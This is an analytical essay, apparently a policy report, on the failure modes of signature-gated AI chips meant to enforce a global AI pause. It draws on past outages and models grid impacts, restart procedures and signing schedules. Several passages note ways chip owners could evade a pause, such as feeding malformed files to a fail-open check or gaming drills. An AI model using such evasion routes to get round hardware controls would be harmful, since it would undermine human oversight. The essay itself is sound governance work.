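VMware makes software that lets one server run many virtual machines, which are simulated computers. On 12 August 2008, customers who had installed its latest update could not start their virtual machines. The message "This product has expired" appeared in a log, although their licences were valid. *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (VMware, 2008) explains that VMware's developers had put an expiry date in the test versions and forgotten to remove it before release.

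Virtual machines that were already running kept working, according to eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008). The software checked the date only when a virtual machine started or moved to another server, so the bug did much less harm than it would have if the software had checked constantly. Signature-gated chips must keep checking while they run, because otherwise an owner could keep using them through a pause by never switching them off.

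VMware suggested setting the server's clock back to before 12 August, but warned that this could disrupt databases and mail servers. It soon released an emergency patch, and VMware's *Updated U2 releases out; letter from Paul; build numbers* (2008) announced a corrected version of the whole product the next morning. The Register (2008) reported that VMware's chief executive then told customers the company had removed all such "time-out" code from its enterprise products and promised not to use it again. A maker of signature-gated chips could not make that promise, because its chips are designed to stop working without a new signature.

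Ten years later, an expired certificate disrupted mobile networks in several countries. A certificate is a signed file that marks a public key as trusted until a stated date. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traces the fault to a certificate in two versions of its network software. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the UK telecoms regulator, adds that Ericsson had written the certificate into the program itself. The certificate expired at 4:30 am UK time on 6 December 2018. The mobile operator O2 had problems for almost 23 hours, affecting all 25 million of its direct customers.

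SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) records that every Ericsson switch in its Tokyo and Osaka centres failed at 1:39 pm, nine minutes after a certificate expired. Having two centres did not help, because both ran the same software. Ericsson told SoftBank that operators in 11 countries had the same failure.

The software had been in use for nine months without showing the fault. Ofcom judged O2's testing robust but found it was not designed to catch this kind of error. O2 did not know the certificate was there. It took about 12 hours to find a fix, and O2 then restored service in phases to avoid overloading the network. SoftBank recovered in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version of the software.

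Signature-gated chips would block both of these quick repairs. They must not let owners turn the clock back, as VMware's customers did, and Petrie's 2024 design also prevents owners from going back to older firmware. The chip maker could reissue the old firmware under a higher version number, but owners would have to wait for it.

### Faults that no update can reach

In November 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that some of its solid-state drives would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months, unless their owners updated the firmware. The number 32,768 is one more than the largest value that a common type of 16-bit counter can hold. Once a drive failed, nobody could recover the drive or its data. Storage systems often keep copies on several drives in case one breaks, but drives that went into service at the same time would fail at about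 the same time, so all the copies could be lost.

A chip's usage meter could have a similar flaw. Suppose the meter has 50 binary digits, so it can count to about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. That is enough for one of Petrie's sample licences of 10¹⁵ clock cycles but not two. If an owner loaded a second licence before using any of the first, the total would wrap round to about 0.87 × 10¹⁵, and the chip would stop after 6 days instead of almost 14. A test that loaded one licence at a time would not reveal the problem. This fault would only lock the chip, since another licence would restart it.

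Errors in the circuits themselves are harder to repair. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, because five entries were missing from a table in its circuits. Intel could not change the chips it had already sold, so it offered replacements and took a $475 million charge. Replacing ten million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion.

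If the faulty circuit rejected only some valid signatures, the signers might be able to work around it by signing again. ECDSA, the signature method in Petrie's main 2025 design, normally uses a new random number each time, so signing the same message twice gives two different valid signatures. If a circuit wrongly rejected one signature in a million, the second would almost certainly work. CrowdStrike used a similar workaround in 2024, when it protected computers that still had the faulty software by changing its checking program to block any further rule that needed a specific value in the 21st field.

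NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a kill switch wired into a chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, and it mainly objects to switches that someone could operate remotely without the owner's consent. But its point about permanence also applies to openly agreed controls. NVIDIA mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that researchers found in processors already in use. Manufacturers could reduce the danger with software updates. They could not do that if the faulty logic were fixed in the circuits and no software could bypass it.

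Some anti-tampering measures would permanently disable chips on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways a chip could respond to an intruder, including blowing its fuses, erasing the settings it needs to communicate, or igniting a thin layer of "nanothermite" to burn its circuits. They also suggest that several tamper detectors could trigger one another. If a firmware error made every detector report an intruder, the chips would destroy themselves, and no signature could restore them. A milder response would make such an accident less harmful. For example, if a chip's usage meters gave conflicting readings, Petrie's 2024 design would discard the rest of the current licence, leaving the chip locked but undamaged.

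### Ten thousand locks in every chip

Petrie's 2025 design could put as many as 10,000 security blocks in one chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, they would together take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits to unlock the chip illegally. But the chip also needs every block to work correctly, so one faulty block can stop it.

Suppose each block has a one-in-a-billion chance of locking by mistake on any given day, which works out to about once every 2.7 million years. A chip with 10,000 blocks then has a one-in-100,000 chance of stopping that day. On average, ten out of a million chips would stop each day, and a cluster of 100,000 would lose one a day.

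Losing even one chip matters because a large training run divides one calculation among all the chips, which constantly exchange results. When one chip stops, the whole run usually halts until the operator replaces it and reloads the last saved copy of the work. O'Gara and colleagues therefore warn about even rare false alarms in large clusters.

One extra interruption a day from the blocks would still be tolerable, because large clusters are already interrupted often. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day, so one more would add about 2%. If each block had a one-in-ten-million chance of locking by mistake each day, the blocks would add 100 interruptions a day and roughly triple the total.

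Chip makers would find it hard to measure such low error rates before selling the chips. If each block had a one-in-a-billion chance of locking by mistake each day, 1,000 test chips with 10,000 blocks each would produce one false lock every 100 days on average, so it would take almost three years to see ten.

A chip could tolerate random false locks if it had spare circuits to take over from one locked block. Chip makers already include spare cores to allow for manufacturing defects. Suppose a chip stopped only when two blocks locked on the same day, and any locked block received a new licence by the next day. If the locks were independent, a cluster of 100,000 chips would then lose a chip about once every 550 years. An attacker would still have to defeat 9,999 blocks out of 10,000, so the spare circuits would weaken security very little.

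Spare circuits would not help if something affected every block at once. Attackers sometimes disturb a chip's voltage to make it skip a security check, and Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset a block's allowance when this happens. A fault in a data centre's power supply could disturb the voltage in a similar way. If the detectors were too sensitive, every chip on the site could lose days of remaining allowance at once, even without a complete power failure.

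### Testing firmware and signatures before they spread

With a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working. CrowdStrike adopted this for its rule files after the outage, and Google promised to spread its policy data more gradually. The same method would work well for catching faults that make chip firmware fail as soon as it runs. It would not reliably catch a fault triggered only by a date, a counter value or an unusual message. SoftBank's software ran for nine months before it failed, and Google's faulty code had passed through a staged rollout.

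To catch delayed faults, chip makers could keep a group of test chips with their clocks, meters and licence numbers set several months ahead. An expiry date like VMware's or a counter limit like the one in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's drives would then stop the test chips first, leaving time to update the others.

Releasing firmware in stages doesn't protect against a bad broadcast signature, because the signature becomes available to every chip at once. The signers could test each signature on every combination of chip model and firmware version before publishing it. With five models and ten firmware versions, there would be 50 combinations. They would have to keep the signature secret during the tests, because an early release would let chips keep running longer after a pause began.

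Operators could add a second check by loading a new signature onto 1% of their chips and waiting a day before loading it onto the rest. CrowdStrike now gives its customers similar control over when they install its files. Waiting is possible only while the old authorization remains valid, so it uses up a day of the grace period. A weekly scheme with no grace period, like the one Buterin describes, would leave no time for this check.

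### Different designs, proofs and a small fixed core

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. Having AI chips from different makers could limit the damage from a bug in the same way. Suppose there are four equally common designs, and each has a 1% chance per year of a bug that stops every chip using it. The world would have about a 4% chance each year of losing a quarter of its chips, compared with a 1% chance of losing all of them if there were only one design. The average loss is the same, but with four designs some chips would almost always keep working.

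That calculation optimistically assumes that the designs fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. AI chips would also have to read the same signatures, so an ambiguity in the shared specification could mislead every maker.

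Variety inside a single chip, by contrast, makes it less reliable. If a chip contains several kinds of security block, as Petrie suggests, a bug in any one kind can stop it.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a circuit or program meets its specification for every possible input. It could have found the missing checks that let CrowdStrike's software read past the end of its list and Google's code crash on a blank field. O'Gara and colleagues think verifying every component would be impractical, but they recommend trying it on the components most critical to security. Petrie's blocks are good candidates because they are small. Checking a signature takes only about 9,000 logic gates.

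A proof that signature-gated chips work correctly should cover the signers' software together with the circuits, because parts proven correct separately can still fail when combined. CrowdStrike's checking program compared files with a definition that listed 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. A proof would have caught this mismatch only if it had covered the rules, the definition and the software on the computers together. Even a proof covering both the signers' software and the circuits would not protect chips against physical defects or wear.

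These points favour a small core fixed in the circuits, which would only check signatures, add to the allowance and count it down. The chip maker could put everything else, including file and network handling, in firmware that it could repair. No faulty update could damage the core, and its small size would make a complete proof more realistic. But any error left in the core would be permanent, so makers would need to test it in large numbers of chips before the regime depended on it.

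### Failing open or failing closed

A check fails closed if a fault in it blocks everything, and fails open if a fault lets everything through. After its 2025 outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open. This is sensible for usage limits, because at worst some customers briefly use more than they should.

Secure Boot, which lets a PC check the software that starts it, also tolerates expired certificates. Microsoft's original certificates for it began to expire in June 2026. Before then, Microsoft told owners that PCs without the replacements would still start but would miss later security updates to their start-up software.

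If chips that need regular signatures kept running when their signature check crashed, an owner could escape a pause by deliberately feeding them a malformed file like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage.

AI chips could have a central off switch like Google's red button, in the form of a special signature that turns off the check. When asked in 2008 whether it could issue a patch within the hour to open a "licensing backdoor", VMware replied that its code had none. Whoever controlled the special signature could end a pause, though requiring all the signers to approve it would reduce that danger. A chip with a bug that rejected every signature would also reject the special one.

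A limited form of failing open seems more promising. If its checking software crashed, a chip could keep running for three extra days, once, and record this in write-once memory. If authorizations last ten days, a pause could then take up to 13 days to take effect, instead of ten. Three days would have outlasted the O2 outage and both Google outages, but not the ten-day recovery from CrowdStrike's update. The timer for the extra days would need its own circuit, because otherwise a bug that disabled the main check could disable the timer too.

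## What would an accidental worldwide stop do, and how would the chips restart?

Suppose all the world's data-centre AI chips need a dated broadcast signature to run, published every seven days and valid for ten, and one week no signature appears. The chips run normally through the three-day grace period, then all halt within minutes of one another when the last signature expires, differing only because their clocks have drifted. Chips that meter their use would stop over hours or days, because their owners loaded the last authorization at different times and ran the chips at different speeds.

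Ordinary processors would keep running, so most websites, email and bank records should stay available. Chatbots, coding assistants and the customer-service lines that rely on them would stop answering. Some programs that use AI only for a minor feature would probably hang too, because nobody has tested them without it.

Much of the damage would be to work that has little to do with developing the most advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers, biology, robotics, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. Instagram's feed runs on large models of this kind.

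A halted training run loses time but can resume later, whereas a halted service permanently loses the requests it would have handled that day. Its customers may have no substitute, because every competitor's chips have stopped too.

### What idle chips cost

The simplest estimate of the direct cost multiplies the number of chips by the hourly rent and the hours they stand idle. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, roughly 40 million would be running in early December 2026.

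EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October rent for an H100 at $2.74 an hour. If the scheme covered 90% of the chips, or 36 million, a stop would cost about $99 million an hour, $2.4 billion a day or $17 billion a week.

The inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Newer chips also rent for more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At that price, the daily cost would be about $3.6 billion.

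Large buyers seem to pay less than the rental price. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, or about $110 million a day. The company had roughly 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If its spending bought that share, all the world's AI compute would cost about $1.8 billion a day at the same rate.

All these figures are rough lower bounds on the total harm, because they count only the rent and leave out the work that depended on the chips. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, cost companies billions of dollars mainly by interrupting their work.

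There would probably also be far more chips by the time a stop happened. Today's chips have no lock, so a scheme could cover only new ones. If every new chip had a lock and capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, locked chips would make up 62% of total capacity after one year and 85% after two. They would reach 90% after about two and a half years, when total capacity would be ten times today's.

### Scanners, radar and city traffic

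NVIDIA argues against kill switches partly by listing equipment that uses its chips: CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, self-driving cars, supercomputers and game consoles. Buterin proposes a signature scheme limited to industrial-scale hardware. Most of the equipment NVIDIA lists would keep working under that scheme because it contains only one or a few built-in processors, with supercomputers the clearest exception.

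Some of the other items could still lose part of their function. A CT scanner would keep producing images, but the program that checks them for tumours might stop if it runs in a data centre. A city's traffic lights would keep changing, but software that adjusts them using camera footage might not work.

Which chips would stop also depends on the definition of "industrial-scale". A lock inside a chip cannot easily detect whether the chip is in a hospital's only AI server or in a cluster of 100,000. If the rule covered every model of data-centre chip, the hospital's server would stop too. If makers sold hospitals an unlocked version, AI developers would try to buy it.

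O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks could cause serious disruption if AI comes to run essential services, and an accidental stop could do the same. They also point out that high-end AI chips are a minute share of all the chips made, but that share doesn't measure how much depends on them.

### When data centres stop drawing power

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If a lot of demand disappears at once, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above normal, which is 60 hertz in North America. The voltage rises too. If either rises too far, protective equipment disconnects power stations, which can turn the surplus into a shortage and cause a blackout.

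Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for an equally sudden loss of demand. *Incident Review*, from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, describes such a loss on 10 July 2024. A failed lightning arrester in Virginia caused six short circuits on a power line in 82 seconds. Some data centres count such disturbances and switch to backup power after three in a minute. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared, and most of it did not return for hours. The grid's frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes.

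Losing a similar amount of demand raises the frequency more on a smaller grid. ERCOT (2025), the operator of the Texas grid, recorded a drop in demand of about 1,560 MW, much of it at oil and gas sites. The frequency reached 60.235 hertz, a rise five times as large as in Virginia, and took more than 12 minutes to recover.

The largest event so far on the grid run by PJM, which covers Virginia and much of the eastern United States, was on 22 July 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that a line fault made Virginia data centres drop 2,970 MW. This raised the voltage, which made a second group of data centres disconnect, and demand fell by about 3,800 MW in total. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm. PJM still said in November that such events "posed serious threats", according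 to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

In those events the data centres moved to backup power, but the grid would also lose their demand if their chips halted. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites. If half of that demand came from signature-gated chips whose signatures expired together, the grid could lose up to 5,000 MW, well above the July record, although halted chips would still draw a little power. In Texas, ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) state that cascading outages become a danger when 3,200 MW of computing load in one area could trip together, and that new transmission lines cannot fully remove the risk.

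AI computing worldwide draws tens of thousands of megawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That demand is spread over many separate grids, so the danger depends on how much of it is on any one grid.

Regulators are working on a related problem. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert of its most serious kind, which it had done only twice before, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. In November NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the US energy regulator, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

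PJM's proposal would make data centres stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. That should prevent a repeat of the July event, but it wouldn't help if signatures expired, because the building would stay connected while its chips stopped using power. Limits on how fast a data centre can change its demand would help more, but PJM hasn't written them yet. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) already asks planners to study the loss of several computing sites at once, including reductions in demand that customers start themselves. Planners could include a shared signature expiry in those studies.

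If a signature failed to appear, grid operators would have a warning that a lightning strike does not give them. They would know to the minute when the chips were due to stop, so they could turn down power stations and ask data centres to reduce their demand beforehand. They could not prepare this way for a bug that stopped the chips without notice.

### Finding the cause

Owners would first need to find out whether the stop was a deliberate pause, which they could not tell from the chips. Each signing body should therefore announce any pause through a separate channel, such as a press conference, that it could still use if it had lost its key.

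If every make of chip stopped, the most likely cause would be a missing or faulty signature. If only one make stopped, the fault would probably be in its firmware or circuits. If chips stopped at one site but kept running elsewhere, the site's operators would check its connection first. Owners could make these comparisons within minutes if they had agreed beforehand where to report stoppages.

Programmers at the signing bodies and chip makers increasingly use AI to read and write code. A worldwide stop would take that AI offline, so they may have to look for the fault without tools they rely on. Google had a similar problem in June 2025, when an outage took down its own status page. The signers could keep a capable model on consumer hardware that is exempt from the signature requirement, and practise repairs without any AI.

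The stop could last hours if a signature was late, days if the firmware was at fault, or permanently if the signers had lost a key that nobody could replace.

### Restarting in stages

Once a valid broadcast signature was available, copies could reach most connected data centres in seconds. A nonce scheme would be slower, because every chip would request new licences at once. If the signers had built just enough capacity for the two licences per block per day that Petrie assumes, serving every block once would take 12 hours, regardless of the number of chips. With ten times the capacity, it would take a little over an hour. The signing service would need to queue requests, or they could overload it.

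The chips should not all return to full power together. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that large computing loads can also cause trouble when they reconnect. After the 2024 event the load returned without serious difficulty, but NERC recommended that grid operators agree with large sites on how fast they can reconnect. If PJM allowed an extra 100 MW a minute across its region, 5,000 MW would take 50 minutes to return, so the grid would add hours rather than days to the restart.

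A broadcast signature makes this harder to arrange, because every owner can use it immediately and most would want to. Grid operators would need direct lines of communication with the data centres, which NERC's alert also recommends. In Petrie's 2025 design, a power cut wipes a chip's allowance, so it would also be wise to wait for a steady supply before loading new licences.

Training runs would resume from their last saved copy. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s saved its work every hour, it would lose half an hour of work on average, worth about $137,000 in rent. Owners who knew when the chips would stop could save just beforehand and lose almost no work.

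In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip's thousands of blocks might run out of allowance at slightly different moments. A program could then keep running briefly with corrupted numbers and save them over good ones. Owners should keep several older saved copies and check the latest one before using it.

### Softer responses to a missing signature

A chip does not have to go straight from full speed to a complete stop. The table gives an example of each alternative and explains how it would weaken a deliberate pause.

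| Response | Benefit in an accident | Cost to a deliberate pause |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings during the grace period | People can look for the fault before chips stop | Almost none |
| Expiry spread over three hours | Electrical demand falls slowly | Up to three hours' delay |
| Slowing to zero over ten days after expiry | Services have time to adapt | Five days' worth of full-speed computing |
| Running at 10% until a signature arrives | The most important work can continue | A tenth of the world's AI compute stays available |
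| Emergency authorization for seven days | Chips restart while the signers find the fault | Up to seven days, if somebody misuses it |

Warnings are the easiest measure to justify. Each chip could report the days left on its authorization, so a missing signature would set off alarms in thousands of places. During a real pause, owners could also see from these warnings how long they had for a last burst of work, but they would know the expiry date anyway.

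Staggering the shutdown over a few hours would cost little more. The factory could give each chip a fixed delay of between zero and three hours, which the chip would add to the expiry time in the signature. A 5,000 MW fall in demand spread over three hours would average 28 MW a minute. Every chip would still use the same signature, so the scheme would remain all-or-nothing.

Staggering the stops over several days would help services more but would weaken a pause. An owner with a million chips could put the 100,000 with the longest delays into one cluster and train on it until almost the end of that period.

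Slowing a chip gradually requires circuits that can limit its performance. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. Restricting its fast on-chip memory in various ways cut performance on typical AI calculations by up to 80%. The change took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond, and required negligible extra circuitry.

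Shrinking one part of the memory greatly slowed the chip when it was processing a prompt, but hardly affected it when it was generating the answer. Making the same memory respond more slowly mainly slowed the chip when it was generating the answer. A signature-gated chip would need both limits, because owners would otherwise switch to the work that the lock slowed least. An 80% cut falls short of the 90% that Buterin wants, though Ma and Forzani found that some limits have a stronger effect when combined.

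Slowing the chips would not weaken a pause if it happened during the grace period. Suppose chips slowed steadily from full speed to zero over the three days after a missed signature. If the signature arrived a day late, owners would lose four hours' worth of computing. In a real pause, the chips would do a day and a half's worth of work in those three days instead of three days' worth. But every late signature would do some harm, whereas an ordinary grace period makes short delays harmless.

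Leaving some capacity running fits Buterin's stated goal of a 90–99% cut, but the remainder would still be large. Ten per cent of 40 million H100-equivalents is 4 million, more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. One per cent is 400,000, about what OpenAI had a year earlier. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so they would control much of the remainder. A chip cannot detect whether it is doing a hospital's work or training a model, so only inspections could stop those companies from using their share to train new models. The percentage would also have to shrink as the number of chips grew, to keep the remainder from growing.

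An emergency authorization would be a spare signature that the signers made in advance and sealed. Every chip would accept it once. It would work even if a signer had since lost its key, while none of the other responses would work for long in that case. But it would not work in a scheme based on nonces, because the signers cannot sign a random number before the chip has generated it. It also would not help if a bug made chips reject every signature.

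It is hard to decide who should keep the spare. If the signers keep it, the deadlock or fire that stops them from signing might also put the spare out of reach. An outside group could use it to interrupt a genuine pause. Sharing it among seven people, any five of whom could release it, would make both problems less likely. At worst, the spare would interrupt a pause once, for seven days, which seems acceptable for protection against a stop that could cost billions of dollars a day.

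### Who keeps running?

A stop would leave some chips working, including consumer hardware, chips made before the scheme, and any that a government had kept out of it. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. If a country with a tenth of the world's chips stayed outside the scheme, it would have almost all the working AI compute during a stop. Governments would have prepared for that before a deliberate pause, but in an accident, the country that lost the most compute might suspect sabotage.

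A stop could also weaken computer security, because companies increasingly use AI to spot intruders and find flaws in their own software, and many of those tools run in large data centres. Criminals could keep using freely available models on gaming computers, and if the expiry time was public, they could prepare attacks for it. Exempting security tools would give every developer a reason to label its work as security. It would be safer for companies to keep simpler tools on ordinary processors and practise switching to them.

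Owners of unlocked chips would profit from a worldwide stop, because it would push the price of the remaining chips far higher. Epoch AI attributes a 30% rise in rental prices in 2026 to tight supply. Somebody who owned many unlocked chips would therefore have a financial motive to make a signature fail.

### Would governments keep the scheme?

One serious false stop would probably end the signature scheme. Castro argues in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that even close US allies would resist chips that Washington could disable. He points out that American officials were alarmed that China might disable cars and port cranes in the United States. Under Buterin's scheme, international bodies would control the switch, but the United States would lose the most in an accident, and companies whose services had failed would complain to its politicians.

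NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government design for encrypted communication that gave the authorities a way to decrypt it. Few people had wanted the chip even before researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

Other systems have stayed in use after embarrassing errors. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to correct it. The state kept the warning system and began requiring a second person to approve each alert. But that error was brief and did little economic damage.

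A false stop would also be the first full test of the scheme. It would show how quickly the chips halted and which ones didn't. Electricity records would help show this, because the operator of a data centre still drawing full power after the signatures expired would need to explain why. If the chips restarted within a day, governments might conclude that a pause was enforceable and bearable.

Learning from an accident takes time, however. Virginia's data centres disconnected about 1,500 MW of load from the grid in July 2024 and again in February 2025. The much larger event of July 2026 came before any binding rule required them to stay connected during grid faults. PJM Inside Lines reports that NERC's requirements are due only in 2027. Governments had strong reasons to keep the grid running while they worked on the problem. They would have less patience with a pause mechanism, because nobody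 sees its benefits until there is a pause.

What happens to the scheme probably depends on how long the stop lasts. It could survive a stop of a few hours if the explanation is clear and the restart goes to plan. After a week, it seems more likely than not to be abandoned. If the stop falls somewhere in between, governments might keep the scheme in name but demand year-long authorizations or exemptions for their armed forces, which would leave little of the pause button that Buterin describes.

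### What drills could show

Planned drills could reveal many of the faults before an accidental stop does. With a broadcast signature, the signers cannot stop only a few chips, but an owner can by not loading the new signature at one site. A drill on 1% of the covered chips for one day would idle 360,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $24 million in rent. A one-hour worldwide stop would cost about $99 million.

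The first drills could take place before a data centre opens. NERC already recommends testing new computing sites at full load and at no load where possible, with the equipment installed. Letting the authorization expire during that test would show how quickly the site's demand fell, whether the cooling system handled the change and how long the chips took to restart.

Later drills could cover a whole region, with organisers warning the grid operator and hospitals first. They would reveal services that depended on AI without their managers knowing, and test whether the licence service could handle many chips requesting signatures at once. The drills should expand slowly, because if the chips failed to restart, the drill would become an accidental stop.

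Drills would be much less informative about a long stop. A company can let requests queue for an hour and a hospital can postpone a scan, but that doesn't show what would happen on the fifth day. Drills also might not reveal which owners planned to evade a real pause, because those owners would have good reason to let their chips stop on time in a drill.

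## How often should chips need a signature, and how long should they run without one?

With dated broadcast signatures, the signers can change the cadence (the time between signatures) and the validity period without altering any chips. They set the validity period through the expiry date in each message. Published designs say little about how to choose either setting. Buterin asks for weekly signatures without explaining why. Petrie writes that regulators can choose how many licences to give each chip, to avoid overburdening owners while keeping an emergency halt possible, but he doesn't suggest a number. A simple model shows roughly which settings work well and which failures no setting can protect against.

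### How long a pause takes to start

If the cadence is C and the validity period is V, the grace period is G = V − C. A pause takes between G and V to start, depending on how recently the signers signed. If they decide to pause at a random moment, the average delay is G + C/2. In the earlier example of weekly signatures that last ten days, this is 6.5 days.

This is the delay for the owner who holds out longest. Owners who support the pause can switch their chips off the same day.

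Any time that chips can run after a signature expires counts as part of V. For example, if signatures last ten days and somebody holds a seven-day emergency authorization that every chip would accept, the signers should plan for a pause to need up to 17 days to take effect.

### How often would a signature arrive too late?

Suppose n signers must all sign. Each one fails at random, on average λ times a year, and takes an average of μ days to repair. Repair times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short, a few are much longer than average, and the time already spent on a repair doesn't affect how much longer it will take. A repaired signer signs immediately if its signature is late.

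Three things determine the number of accidental stops:

1. The signers have nλ failures a year between them.
2. A failure does no harm if the signer recovers before the next signature is due. The share of failures that last until the due date is (μ/C)(1 − e^(−C/μ)).
3. Of those, a share e^(−G/μ) also outlast the grace period, and the chips stop.

Multiplying these together gives:

**accidental stops a year ≈ nλ × (μ/C)(1 − e^(−C/μ)) × e^(−G/μ)**

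The formula counts two overlapping failures as two stops, so it slightly overstates the total. The table uses three signers that each fail once a year and take a day to repair on average.

| Signing | Validity | Grace period | Pause starts after | Average | Accidental stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 days | None | 0–7 days | 3.5 days | 0.43 |
| Weekly | 10 days | 3 days | 3–10 days | 6.5 days | 0.02 |
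| Weekly | 14 days | 7 days | 7–14 days | 10.5 days | 0.0004 |
| Daily | 2 days | 1 day | 1–2 days | 1.5 days | 0.7 |
| Daily | 4 days | 3 days | 3–4 days | 3.5 days | 0.09 |
| Daily | 7 days | 6 days | 6–7 days | 6.5 days | 0.005 |

The first row shows Buterin's scheme with signatures that each last exactly a week. That scheme would stop the world's chips about once every two years and four months, even though each signer works more than 99.7% of the time.

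Daily signatures that last seven days would cause an accidental stop about once every 213 years, which is about ninety times less often than weekly signatures that last seven days. The longest possible pause delay is seven days under both schedules. A weekly signer that fails just before a signature is due has no time to recover, whereas a daily signer has at least six days because the chips' latest signature is at most a day old when it breaks down.

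Part of this improvement comes from pauses taking longer to start. With weekly signing and no grace period, a pause can sometimes start within hours, but with daily signing and seven-day validity it always takes at least six days. A fairer comparison is between schedules with the same average delay. Weekly signatures that last seven days and daily signatures that last four both average 3.5 days, but daily signing causes about 4.5 times fewer accidental stops, and its longest delay is four days instead of seven.

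Signing more than once a day prevents few additional stops. With signatures that last seven days, hourly signing would lead to 0.0028 stops a year, compared with 0.0047 for daily signing. The biggest reduction comes from shortening the interval between signatures to about the length of a typical repair. Even signing twice a week, with the same seven-day validity, would reduce stops from 0.43 a year to 0.025.

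The model also gives a rough cost for a faster pause. It assumes that the time already spent on a repair doesn't affect the time left, so once chips stop by accident, they stay stopped for a day on average. At the earlier estimate of $2.4 billion a day in idle chips, daily signing with seven-day validity would cost about $11 million a year in accidental stops. Weekly signing with 14-day validity would cost about $1 million a year, but a pause would take four days longer to start on average. If the world needed one real pause every 20 years, starting each one four days sooner would cost about $200 million. That seems cheap, although the estimate leaves out the cost of disrupting work that depended on the chips.

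### When repairs take longer

The number of accidental stops depends much more on how long repairs take than on how often signers fail. Doubling the rate of signer failures would double the number of stops, but with daily signing and seven-day validity, increasing the average repair time from one day to two would cause 25 times as many. The next table shows accidental stops a year for three average repair times.

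| Signing and validity | 1-day repairs | 3-day repairs | 10-day repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 7 days | 0.43 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Weekly, 14 days | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Daily, 7 days | 0.005 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Daily, 14 days | 0.000004 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

With ten-day repairs, daily signing with seven-day validity stops the chips about 1.6 times a year and loses almost all of its ninetyfold advantage over Buterin's weekly scheme. Reducing this to one stop a century would take a grace period of about 57 days, compared with just over five days if repairs took one day. A spare signing machine that staff can start within hours may therefore help more than a machine that rarely breaks.

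The model also assumes that a repair starts as soon as something fails. A signer that has lost its key may not notice until it next tries to sign. If every failure went unnoticed until the next signature was due, weekly signing with seven-day validity would stop the chips three times a year. Daily signing with the same validity would stop them 0.007 times a year, because each signature also tests the equipment. Signers who preferred a weekly schedule could get the same benefit by signing a daily test message that chips would not accept.

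Very long failures are a bigger problem. Suppose that 99 in 100 failures take an average of one day to repair, and the other, perhaps a political deadlock, takes an average of 100 days. Daily signing with seven-day validity would then stop the chips about once every 30 years instead of every 213, and deadlocks would cause most of the stops. Doubling the validity would hardly help. A grace period of 69 days would outlast only half of these deadlocks, and any pause would take at least 69 days to start. The deadlocks over aid to Syria and the WTO's Appellate Body lasted even longer. The remedies for such failures are spare signers or a duty to sign unless told to stop.

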